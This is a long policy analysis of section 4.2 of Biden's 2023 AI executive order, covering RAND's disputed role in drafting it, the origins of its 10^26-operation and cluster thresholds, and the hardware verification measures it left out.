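RAND has acknowledged that it advised the White House on the order, but accounts differ on how much. The main source is Brendan Bordelon's December 2023 Politico article, *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, relied on it in a September letter to Matheny. By Cruz's account, Matheny openly admitted, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped to draft it. Politico then reported that Alstott (Cruz gives only his job title) and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rules. A RAND spokesperson replied that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

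These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A recommendation for a provision of an executive order can take the form of draft text, and RAND could call that draft "initial" if White House staff later rewrote it. Both sides agree that RAND sent the White House proposals before the order came out, but nobody has published a RAND draft to compare with the final text. Without one, it is impossible to say whether RAND wrote section 4.2 or suggested some of its contents to the officials who wrote it.

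Cruz was not a neutral source. His letter presents the order as a plan to control speech and complains of "woke AI 'safety' standards", though section 4.2 has no rules about what people or models may say. He may still be right about RAND's role, and he asked the right questions. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in the drafting in detail and to name everyone there who had worked on the order. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) reports that he also asked for a list of meetings. Full answers would establish much more than the article or the spokesperson's reply does.

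The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) draws on personnel records that the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. While Matheny was at the White House, between March 2021 and June 2022, he hired Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy. The two knew each other from CSET, where Matheny was the founding director and Buchanan ran a project on AI and cybersecurity. Matheny hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month.

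Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser on AI, so when RAND wanted to put a proposal to the White House in 2023, its president, Matheny, already knew someone there who would understand it. But the records concern a job that Buchanan took at least 16 months before the order, and they don't show who drafted the order or whether he and Matheny ever discussed it. The main policy the Washington Examiner credits to Buchanan is the restriction on chip exports to China. He told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same Act to hire AI experts.

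A plausible reason for the White House to turn to RAND is that officials with little time and few specialists tend to call former colleagues. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who testified alongside Alstott in September 2023, told senators that they had both recently left government and that the government had "a dramatic shortage of AI talent".

### The criticism of RAND's funding

Journalists were covering the money behind AI policy research before Biden signed the order. In October 2023, Lazzaro (2023) discussed in *Fortune* an earlier Politico report on Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. That same week, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023)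 described several new groups with similar backing, some of which wanted limits on the development of advanced models.

Cruz applied this criticism to RAND in the Senate Commerce Committee letter. He noted that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, partly for work on risks from advanced AI, and that Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute, which places the fellows. He also named Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the AI company's board, and mentioned a RAND adjunct who had been on OpenAI's board. He concluded that RAND has close ties to companies that benefit from the order.

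Parts of this are wrong or out of date. Cruz calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. It was not, although Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Anthropic has said that Matheny left its trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, but he was a trustee when Biden signed the order, so the concern still applies to that period.

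RAND states in a footnote to each testimony that it manages conflicts of interest through staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure, and that witnesses speak for themselves, not for its sponsors. The Washington Examiner, which is otherwise critical, concedes that ties to a think tank do not prove that its donors dictated anyone's opinions. Donors often fund people who already agree with them. A more modest complaint, that some views get a better hearing in Washington because rich people fund them, still seems fair on the evidence of 2023.

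Cruz also wrote to federal agencies in 2024, accusing large AI companies of using fellows to advance an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the government. That accusation is hard to support for section 4.2, because its duties fell on the companies that could afford the largest training runs. Anthropic and OpenAI would have been among the first to report, while a small competitor would have had nothing to do. A large company might still welcome rules as a barrier to newcomers, but a report is a small burden for a company spending $70 million on a single run. The independent assessments in Alstott's proposal would have been a much greater obstacle, but the order did not include them.

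### Did the order take all six of Alstott's recommendations?

To support his case against RAND, Cruz writes that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that Alstott made to the Senate subcommittee. The order, as published in the Federal Register, addresses the subjects of five of them but rarely requires what Alstott recommended.

The order most closely matches Alstott's first recommendation, that owners of computing clusters report them. Section 4.2(a)(ii) required this, but with a higher threshold. Reaching it would take 100,000 chips running at 10^15 operations per second each, rather than his 10,000. He also wanted the owners to have adequate cybersecurity, which section 4.2 did not require of them, and a know-your-customer process for anyone running a computation large enough to train a powerful model. The order put similar customer-checking duties on cloud providers, but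 only for foreign customers.

The drafters kept Alstott's threshold of 10^26 operations but weakened his proposed rule on protecting models from theft. He wanted developers training models above that threshold to maintain responsible security during and after training. Section 4.2(a) only required them to describe their protections, so a company could have complied by reporting that its security was poor.

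The order left out Alstott's third recommendation. It did not set up an independent assessment of the largest models or give anyone the power to hold one back. It required companies to report the results of their own red-teaming, so the government would learn something about the dangers Alstott wanted assessed, but from the developers themselves.

Sections 4.2 and 4.4 do not contain a safe harbour either. Alstott used the term for an arrangement in which companies and government agencies could tell each other about safety and security problems and work on solutions together. The name suggests that companies would not face penalties for what they disclosed, since penalties would discourage disclosure. Reports under section 4.2 went only from companies to the government, and the order offered no protection in return. The closest provision elsewhere in the order, though very different, is a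 programme in section 8 for collecting reports of clinical errors caused by AI in healthcare.

The last two recommendations concern biology. Some companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, and some laboratories make it themselves with benchtop machines. Alstott wanted providers of both the DNA and the machines to verify their customers' identities and to screen any order longer than a set length (he suggested 50 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA) for its potential to cause disease. Section 4.4(b) took up both ideas, giving OSTP 180 days to write a framework for screening orders and customers.

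But the framework was meant to "encourage" providers to screen, not to compel them. Agencies that fund life sciences research had to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, while private buyers could use other suppliers. The order did not include Alstott's figure of 50 base pairs. When OSTP published the framework in April 2024, it set the minimum length at 200 base pairs and planned to lower it to 50 in October 2026.

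None of the six went into the order in full. The parts that did were ones the president could require under existing law. The Defense Production Act lets him demand information, and agencies can attach conditions to their own grants. Stopping the release of a model, making every DNA supplier screen its orders or shielding companies from liability would probably have needed a new statute. Alstott was speaking to legislators who could pass one, but they were not hopeful. Senator Mitt Romney told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, and that Congress drafting such a bill was "just not going to happen."

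The comparison also can't show whether the drafters took anything from Alstott's testimony. He testified 41 days before Biden signed the order, when the White House must already have been well into the drafting. If RAND was sending proposals to the White House at the same time, as it more or less admits, Alstott may have been telling the Senate what RAND had already told the president's staff. Or he may have known what was in the draft and left his recommendations unchanged because he wanted Congress to go further.

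### Other possible sources

Other organisations besides RAND were also giving the White House ideas. On 21 July 2023, the day after the CNAS researchers sent their response, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights. Eight more companies joined in September.

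The White House called the document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, and used the same three adjectives in the title of the order. There is a closer match in the detail. The companies agreed to pay particular attention in their testing to these subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- the use of tools, including the capacity to control physical systems
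- the ability of models to copy themselves
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The order required companies to report red-team results on the first four, somewhat reworded but in the same sequence, until NIST had written its guidance. Matheny and Alstott both recommended red-teaming, but neither set out such a list. The commitments are therefore a much more likely source for this part of section 4.2 than RAND.

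The July commitments also gave the White House a reason to ask for reports, since companies that had promised to test their models and protect their model weights could hardly object in October to telling the government how they were doing it. Officials were interested in red-teaming before either the commitments or the order. At the June hearing in the House, Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow who had led work on AI ethics at Twitter, said that she was helping to design the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet, with White House support.

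The commitments did not specify how to measure a model's power. They applied to models more powerful than those already released, such as GPT-4, and a company could dispute whether its next model was more powerful overall. Alstott described 10^26 operations as several times more than anyone had used before, so a threshold at that level would cover roughly the same models and avoid that dispute.

Some companies were also asking for stricter regulation than the order imposed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license work on AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Microsoft also argued for licences that month. In June, Anthropic responded to a Commerce Department consultation with the more modest proposal that developers should report large training runs to the government in advance. This is the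 central idea of section 4.2(a), which would apply to Anthropic itself, and Commerce received the proposal in the same month that Matheny suggested the figure of 10^26 operations to the House.

Licensing drew objections in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, contrasted it with registration at the June hearing. She doubted that Congress or the agencies knew enough to decide when to grant a licence, but thought registration would still let the government oversee developers and prevent harm. Chowdhury warned that onerous licensing would stop students and hobbyists from experimenting. Section 4.2 is closer to the registration Lofgren described than to the licence Altman proposed, though this may be less because of anyone's arguments than because the president could not create a licensing system on his own.

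The chip export controls of October 2022 are another possible source of the order's reporting rules. BIS wrote them to keep advanced AI chips and supercomputers out of China, and they did not require American companies to report what they trained at home. But because of them, BIS already had a rule with numerical thresholds for computing power when it was assigned to run the order's reporting. That rule defined a supercomputer by its theoretical maximum capacity, starting at 10^17 operations per second on 64-bit numbers, and by the space it took up. The order's definition of a cluster also uses theoretical maximum capacity, but it sets a much higher threshold and has a condition about networking instead of volume.

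The export rule may also explain why Matheny, in his April testimony, first expressed his threshold for training runs in bit operations, an unusual unit. The rule measured a chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each operation. Matheny had left the White House four months before BIS issued the rule, but Buchanan, whom he had hired, was one of its main architects, according to Semafor. The controls and the RAND route are therefore partly connected, because some of the same people were involved in both.

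Neither the export rule nor the commitments contain a threshold for the total compute of a training run. The figure of 10^26 operations appears in Matheny's testimony in June, in Alstott's in September and in the order in October.

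## Where did the thresholds come from, and what did they catch?

Two weeks after Matheny suggested 10^26 operations to the House Science Committee, the same figure appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), published on 6 July 2023. The paper proposed a way to govern "frontier" models, meaning highly capable ones that could pose severe risks to public safety. Its co-authors included Shavit, Brundage, Avin, Whittlestone and Fist, so some of the people working on how to monitor compute were also discussing where a legal threshold might go.

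### The choice of 10^26 operations

In an appendix to the paper, Anderljung and colleagues considered how a law could define a frontier model. They wanted developers to know before training whether the rules would apply to them. They suggested that a regulator could treat any foundation model as potentially dangerous if its training took more than a set amount of compute, and gave 10^26 operations as an example. Later in the appendix, they suggested that a regulator could begin by exempting every model below "(say) 1E26 FLOP", the same amount. They estimated that a run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing, so the exemption would cover universities and small companies.

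They did not derive the number from evidence about any particular danger. They wrote that they had no "definite recommendation", and that no broadly capable model so far seemed dangerous enough to count. A second appendix reviews the evidence that models trained with more compute tend to be better at more tasks. That evidence is a reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't help decide where to set it.

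It is unclear who had the figure first. Matheny's testimony came earlier, but a paper with so many authors takes months to write, and researchers usually circulate drafts.

Matheny's figure from April, 10^27 bit operations, may have been almost the same threshold in a different unit. He did not define the unit, but if it works as in the 2022 export rule, dividing by the number of bits gives ordinary operations:

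10^27 ÷ 16 = 6.25 × 10^25 operations, at 16 bits

10^27 ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10^26 operations, at 8 bits

Developers mostly trained large models with 16-bit numbers in 2023, so the June figure would have raised his threshold by 60% for most large runs. It would have lowered the threshold by 20% for runs that used 8-bit numbers. In both cases, 10^26 is the nearest power of ten, and legislators could use it without adopting an obscure unit.

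The idea of a compute threshold had many supporters by then. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) lists several from 2023. On 22 May, OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on capability "or resources like compute" as a starting point for governing superintelligence. Three days later, Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate. In July, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues called for a national registry of large AI models. The White House could have taken the idea from any of them, so the specific number is better evidence of influence than the idea.

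The order gives no reason for any of its thresholds, and the government does not seem to have published one elsewhere. The closest thing to an official explanation comes second-hand from Paul Scharre, a researcher at CNAS. He said a Biden administration official had described the threshold as meant to miss current models but probably catch the next generation, according to an article CNAS (2023) carried two days after Biden signed the order.

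That fits the estimates available at the time. The article cites Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training. Epoch estimated that GPT-4's training used about a fifth of the threshold compute, and found that training compute had doubled every six months for a decade. At that pace, compute grows fivefold in about 14 months, so counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a model would have crossed 10^26 in the spring of 2024.

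The official's explanation would also fit a threshold of 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold "arbitrary", which is fair because nobody had found evidence that danger begins at 10^26. But many useful legal limits are arbitrary in that sense. An early version of Heim and Koessler's paper, which Heim published alone in April 2024, compares compute thresholds to speed limits and to the distance that boats must keep from whales. Officials most likely wanted a threshold just above existing models and chose a round number that researchers and witnesses were already using.

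One weakness of a threshold just above existing models, such as the order's 10^26 operations, is that a model's new abilities are hard to predict at that scale, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper says a threshold of 10^25, at the frontier, would cover models that may already be dangerous, while 10^24 would be the most cautious but could burden developers unnecessarily. The European Union chose 10^25 for its AI Act. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, which put it above the EU's threshold but below the order's. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, told developers on both sides of the Atlantic to expect "a lot of time dealing with government agencies" once they crossed their local threshold, though the European law makes them assess and reduce risks, while the order made them report.

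### How large was a large cluster?

The order's threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, is harder to interpret because a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number, which the order doesn't specify. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, can do about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Reaching the threshold would take about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,000 at 8 bits.

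The choice of precision could decide whether some owners had to report. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so 100,000 of them have a capacity of 9.9 × 10^19, just under the threshold. At 8 bits, their capacity is almost double the threshold. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024. The order's phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using the faster figure, but a company could argue that "for training AI" means the precision it trains with.

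At 16 bits, the order's cluster threshold was ten times looser than Alstott's. The difference matters because of how long each cluster would need for a training run of 10^26 operations. Chips in a real run might average 40% of their theoretical speed, which gives these times:

| Cluster | Time at theoretical peak | Time at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s (Matheny's example) | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
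| 10,000 H100s (Alstott's proposal) | 116 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 H100s (the order, at 16 bits) | 11.6 days | 29 days |

At 40% of peak performance, a cluster would need about 7,900 H100s to finish a run of 10^26 operations within a year, so Alstott's cluster threshold would have covered most clusters able to train a reportable model in that time. Under the order's higher threshold, a developer with 32,000 H100s could train a reportable model in three months without having a reportable cluster.

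Commerce would therefore have had trouble using one set of reports to check the other. A company that reported a model of 10^26 operations but no cluster would not have looked suspicious, because it could have trained the model on too few machines to require a report. A cluster large enough to report could train a model past the threshold in a month, so Commerce might have had little time to ask questions if the owner had not reported the run in advance. The definition of a cluster also covered only machines in a single datacenter, so a company could own far more than 100,000 chips across several sites without having to report any.

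### The lower threshold for biology

It is unclear where the 10^23 threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences came from. The number does not appear in Matheny's April testimony or in Alstott's. It may be lower than the general threshold because biology models were much smaller. Heim wrote in his April 2024 version that the largest might have used only about 10^23 operations. If so, the drafters set the biology threshold at about the level of the largest biology models, and the general threshold several times above the largest general models.

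Heim knew of one model that seemed to exceed the biology threshold. He was probably thinking of xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, which Epoch AI estimated took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. In June 2024 an American company, EvolutionaryScale, announced ESM3, another protein model, and gave its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, more than ten times the threshold. The order was still in force, and on compute alone ESM3 should have triggered a report. But a model specialised in proteins may be too narrow to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, so EvolutionaryScale could have argued that it didn't have to report ESM3.

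Heim disliked this threshold, partly because he worried that it would apply to many people whose models posed little risk. He and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million. At that rate, a run of 10^23 would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The threshold was also easy to get around, since a developer could add enough other data that the training no longer used "primarily" biological sequences. Heim proposed counting all the compute in any run that included biological data.

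He also doubted that a single threshold would suit every biology model. A threshold of 10^23 might be right for models that predict what proteins do, he wrote, but models that predict how a virus could escape the immune system might need a lower one. He expected older public health measures, such as testing wastewater for pathogens and screening orders for synthetic DNA, to do more good for the money. This seems right for the order, since DNA screening can keep a would-be attacker from getting the materials, whereas the government only learns from a report that a model exists.

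### Which general models crossed 10^26?

Few if any models crossed the 10^26 threshold before the order was revoked on 20 January 2025. In April 2024, Heim knew of no model above it. Later that year, KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reported that no publicly available model met the threshold in a California bill, which used the same number and also required a cost of at least $100 million. No model that a company released before the revocation is publicly known to have crossed 10^26.

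xAI came very close to that date with Grok-3, which it released on 17 February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Even at full theoretical speed, 100,000 H100s would need 53 days for that, and at 40% of peak, 200,000 would need 67. xAI must have done much of the training while the order was still in force, and it had presumably planned the run well before then. xAI would therefore probably have had to report Grok-3, even though the public first saw the model after the duty had ended.

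The official Scharre cited was thus right that the next generation of models would cross the threshold, but this took longer than the trend implied. By Epoch's estimates, the threshold was about five times GPT-4's training compute, and Grok-3 used about 23 times as much as GPT-4. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, only slightly more than Grok-3.

There is no reliable public count of the models now above 10^26. Heim notes that researchers used to publish training compute with their results but do so less often now, probably for competitive reasons. Outsiders have to estimate it from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Companies rarely disclose enough for this, and public estimates are lacking for the closed models of 2026, whose weights only their developers hold. Reports under the order would have given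 the government figures that nobody outside the companies could otherwise know or check.

### The argument for counting compute

Heim compares training compute with other measures that a government could use to decide which models need attention. He calls his ratings a first pass. A selection shows why he prefers compute:

| Measure | How well it tracks risk | Ease of measurement | Known before training? |
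|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium to high | High | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Medium to low | High | Yes |
| Amount of training data | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Capabilities | High | Low | No |
| Impacts | Very high | Low | No |

A model's capabilities and its effects on the world are better measures of risk than its training compute, but a government learns about them later and with more difficulty. Parameters are easy to count, but a huge untrained model can't do anything, and developers can sometimes remove parameters from a finished model with little loss. By contrast, a company that cuts its training compute without improving its methods will usually get a weaker model, which is also likely to be less dangerous. Companies already try hard to save compute because it is expensive.

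Pistillo and colleagues make a similar case and add that compute can be verified after training. Heim explains that a cloud provider could notice when a customer uses enough compute to cross a threshold, even without seeing the customer's code or data, but the order made little use of this.

Both papers treat a compute threshold as a first filter, not a measure of danger, and call for a closer look at the models above it. In Heim's scheme, capability tests then determine which of those models need stricter rules. The order included a threshold but no independent tests of the models above it, and critics of compute thresholds often blame the threshold itself for the lack of tests.

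Under the order, a company training a model above the 10^26 threshold would have had to report the run but could then have continued it. KSL's story about the regulations quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who objected to the threshold in 2024 by asking, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" His worry would be reasonable if the order had banned such models or required a licence that a company might not get.

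### Cheaper algorithms

A more serious problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. A CNAS report on AI trends estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. If that held, abilities that cost $70 million in compute today would cost $70,000 in five years. Part of the fall comes from better chips, which make each operation cheaper but don't change how many a model needs. The rest comes from better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations, so more capable models can stay below a fixed threshold.

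Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this and suggested that the threshold could fall automatically, using a formula based on new models' scores on standard tests, much as some sums of money set in law rise with inflation. They also warned that someone could take a published model from just below the threshold and train it further until the total was above it. As a possible solution, they suggested minimal requirements for publishing models within a factor of ten or a hundred of the threshold.

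Heim disagrees that the threshold has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. He argues that it could even rise, because society might learn to cope with models of a given ability, for instance by using them for defence, and experiments might show that some are less dangerous than people feared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which calls 10^26 a standard for extra scrutiny, also expects the threshold to rise, so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems.

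These proposals conflict because they have different aims. To learn about every model above some level of danger, the government has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If it instead wants early notice of new abilities, it has to raise the threshold as the largest models grow, and accept that others will later reproduce those abilities below the threshold. Heim thinks early notice is valuable because today's largest models show what smaller developers will soon be able to do. The order directed Commerce to update the thresholds "as needed" but did not specify which aim they should serve.

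On the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of the computation set as the order's reporting threshold, not counting the extra training that turned V3 into R1. An American company could have trained the same base model without having to report it.

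### Compute spent after pre-training

R1 also illustrates a second problem, which is that developers can greatly improve a model after pre-training. They can use reinforcement learning, for instance, in which the model tries many problems and learns from the answers that turn out to be right. Heim estimated in April 2024 that post-training improvements could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, about the same as GPT-4, might then match an unimproved model trained with 10^26 or more.

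He proposed setting the threshold low enough to leave room for this, and he believed the order had done so. He did not expect the improvements to make up for several generations of growth in compute. The DeepSeek case is consistent with his estimate, since even multiplied by 20, V3's training compute is 6.6 × 10^25, still below the threshold.

He counted only pre-training because the later stages add very little compute, but that no longer always holds. When xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". If the two stages use similar amounts of compute, a rule that counts only pre-training misses about half of the total. A government can fix this by counting both, as BIS proposed in 2024, though companies would then need to track compute across many smaller runs.

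Counting both would not solve the problem if a company shifted its effort from the largest runs to better methods. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. A threshold between the two amounts would have caught GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Models can also do better on hard problems by working on them for longer during use, and a count of training operations doesn't include that extra computation.

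Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere and co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, made the broadest case against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds like the order's would probably fail to reduce risk. Recent small models often outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier, partly because of better data. This is strong evidence against keeping the same threshold for years, but weaker evidence against using compute to choose among models from the same year, when developers have similar methods and the largest runs still tend to produce the most capable models.

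*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. A rule that relies on two proxies can stop serving its purpose even if everyone follows it. One draft of the California bill therefore also covered models expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. That would have helped account for more efficient algorithms, but developers would have had to predict performance before training, which a compute threshold is meant to avoid.

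By 2026 the federal government was moving towards measuring capabilities directly. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes the order President Trump signed on 2 June as laying the groundwork for a government benchmark to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The paper calls this a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order had. A benchmark is probably better for judging a finished model, but it can't give the government advance notice of a training run.

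## Which hardware checks were left out, and why?

Under the order, the government would learn of a training run in advance only if the company reported it. Before October 2023, researchers and congressional witnesses had proposed seven hardware measures that would have given officials some evidence or control of their own. Section 4.2 adopted none of them in full. Its reports on computing clusters were a weak version of one proposal, a directory of chips. In place of the other six, it either relied on the company's own account or required nothing.

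| Measure | How far it had got by October 2023 | What section 4.2 had in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Logging by chip firmware | Research only, mainly by Shavit | The company's report of current and planned training |
| Attestation of firmware | Research only | Nothing |
| Directory of chips and their owners | Research, plus one sentence of Senate testimony about tracking hardware | The location and total power of the largest clusters |
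| Physical inspection of chips | Research only | Nothing |
| Verified training transcripts | Research only | The company's description of its training and its red-team results |
| Remotely throttled chips | Matheny recommended them to Congress in April, for exports | Nothing |
| Controls built into chips | Matheny recommended them to Congress in April and June, as research | Nothing |

An inspector with a chip directory could pick a chip by serial number and ask to see it, which a cluster report doesn't allow. Suppose the owner of 150,000 H100s reported the cluster and then sold 20,000 of the chips to someone who hid them. The cluster would still be above the reporting threshold, at about 1.3 × 10^20 operations per second. Even if the owner reported the lower figure, Commerce would not know which chips were gone or who had them.

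Matheny's two measures had a different purpose from the other five. Matheny wanted to keep advanced AI away from "bad actors", whereas Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to detect a forbidden training run after it had happened. Remote throttling would let the exporting side keep some control over a chip after it had gone abroad. Neither remote throttling nor the built-in controls would have let Commerce check whether an American company's report was true.

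### Were the hardware ideas dropped?

The White House may have considered verification and settled for self-reporting. The best evidence is that some checks needed no new technology. Officials could have visited a datacenter and counted the machines. Chipmakers know who their direct customers are, so Commerce could have started a basic directory from sales records. The Defense Production Act mentions inspecting premises, and Alstott had asked the Senate for independent assessments of large models six weeks before the order. Those assessments concerned models rather than chips, but they would have given the government evidence beyond the company's own reports.

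Whistleblowers can also reveal an undeclared run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, although their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Section 4.2 did not set up such a programme. It also did not direct anyone to study hardware checks, although the drafters were willing to allow more time for difficult work, such as the 270 days they gave NIST to write its testing guidance.

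The people advising the government had treated chip controls as a long-term project, which supports the other reading. Matheny listed them among his research moon shots, the CNAS summary and Alstott's recommendations left them out, and Murdick told the Senate he saw no clear way to implement them. Shavit, too, presented his system as a high-level design, not a "shovel-ready solution".

Matheny's list of moon shots also included general methods for evaluating the safety of AI systems before deployment. Those methods were also immature in 2023, yet the order directed NIST to write guidance on testing and required companies to report their results. An idea could therefore be unfinished and still get into the order. Testing had a large advantage because companies already did some of it and had promised in July to do more, while none was offering to log its training runs in firmware for inspectors.

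There is no evidence that anyone had proposed firmware logs, attestation or transcripts to the White House as rules ready for use, so "dropped" is the wrong word for them. It fits inspections and chip tracking better, because the government could have begun those in a simple form. Even so, the order's drafters may not have been the ones who dropped them. Matheny's proposals in April and June already relied on companies' own reports, with no check on whether those reports were true. Most of the verification described in the research papers was therefore already missing from the testimony, months before Biden signed the order.

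### Possible reasons for the omission

Section 4.2 contains no hardware checks and does not explain why. Several obstacles to such checks are well documented, but the idea that any of them influenced the drafters is an inference.

The technical problems are the best documented. Nobody had a test that a forged transcript could not pass. The obvious alternative was a cryptographic proof that a computer had run a model correctly, which would not reveal the details, but Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for the largest training runs. Nearly two years after the order, Baker and colleagues still thought researchers needed to make substantial progress before checks in or attached to chips could stop a determined cheat. A compulsory check in 2023 might have given officials false confidence. These problems are probably enough to explain why the order did not require logs, attestation or transcripts,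 but they don't explain why it did not require visits to datacenters.

Another documented obstacle was that many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features. A rule for new chips would have left developers free to train on old ones. It is reasonable to infer that this made hardware rules less attractive, because the government would have waited years for the benefits.

The choice of statute is probably another reason hardware checks were left out. The drafters relied on the Defense Production Act's power to demand information, which fits a duty to report. Ordering Nvidia to change the firmware in its products would have regulated the product itself, and would have been much easier to challenge in court. The order's reliance on the Act is documented, but it is an inference that this limited the drafters' ambitions. The statute cannot be the whole explanation, because the same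 section of the Act also refers to inspections.

Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting duties. Nobody could have designed, tested and installed training logs in that time. A 2025 bill on a much simpler task, checking where exported chips are, gave Commerce 180 days, and a 2026 version extended this to a year. But the White House chose the 90-day deadline itself, so the deadline may be better evidence that officials wanted something they could do quickly than that they could not do more.

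Researchers worried about confidentiality. A developer's weights and training data are among its most valuable secrets, and a neutral cluster that received them from several companies would be an obvious target for thieves. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. It is not known whether confidentiality worried the drafters. It seems a weak explanation for the lack of inspections, since companies already had to give the government sensitive information about their security and the dangers of their models.

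Industry resistance is well documented, but the clear examples come from after the order. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed compulsory chip tracking as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has also responded to tracking proposals by saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* recounts. These statements suggest that chipmakers would have opposed hardware rules in 2023, but they don't show that chipmakers did, and there was no specific requirement to oppose at the time.

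The missing inspections are therefore harder to explain than the missing chip features. Officials probably left inspections out because they wanted rules within three months and the proposals in front of them treated a company's report as sufficient.

### What a company's report can reveal

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale computing into two tasks. The first is to check an organisation's declarations by confirming that its models came from the training it describes and have the properties the rules require. The second is to check that the organisation has left nothing out, which means accounting for all the computing in known datacenters and looking for hidden datacenters or collections of chips. The order required declarations but did not provide for either kind of check.

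Declarations are still useful because they can contain much that outsiders could not otherwise learn. An official who reads reports from several companies might also notice a problem that each company thought was unique to its own model. A company that makes a false statement also takes a risk that it would avoid by staying silent, because an employee or investigator who knows the truth can point to the exact sentence that is wrong.

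Reports are much less useful for finding a run that the company has left out. Imagine an owner with 100,000 H100s that run for 90 days at 40% of their theoretical speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The owner tells Commerce about the cluster and says it used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, just under the reporting threshold, and the remaining 2.2 × 10^26 or so to run finished models for customers. Those remaining operations would be enough for two secret training runs above the threshold, and the cluster report would be the same whether or not the owner was telling the truth.

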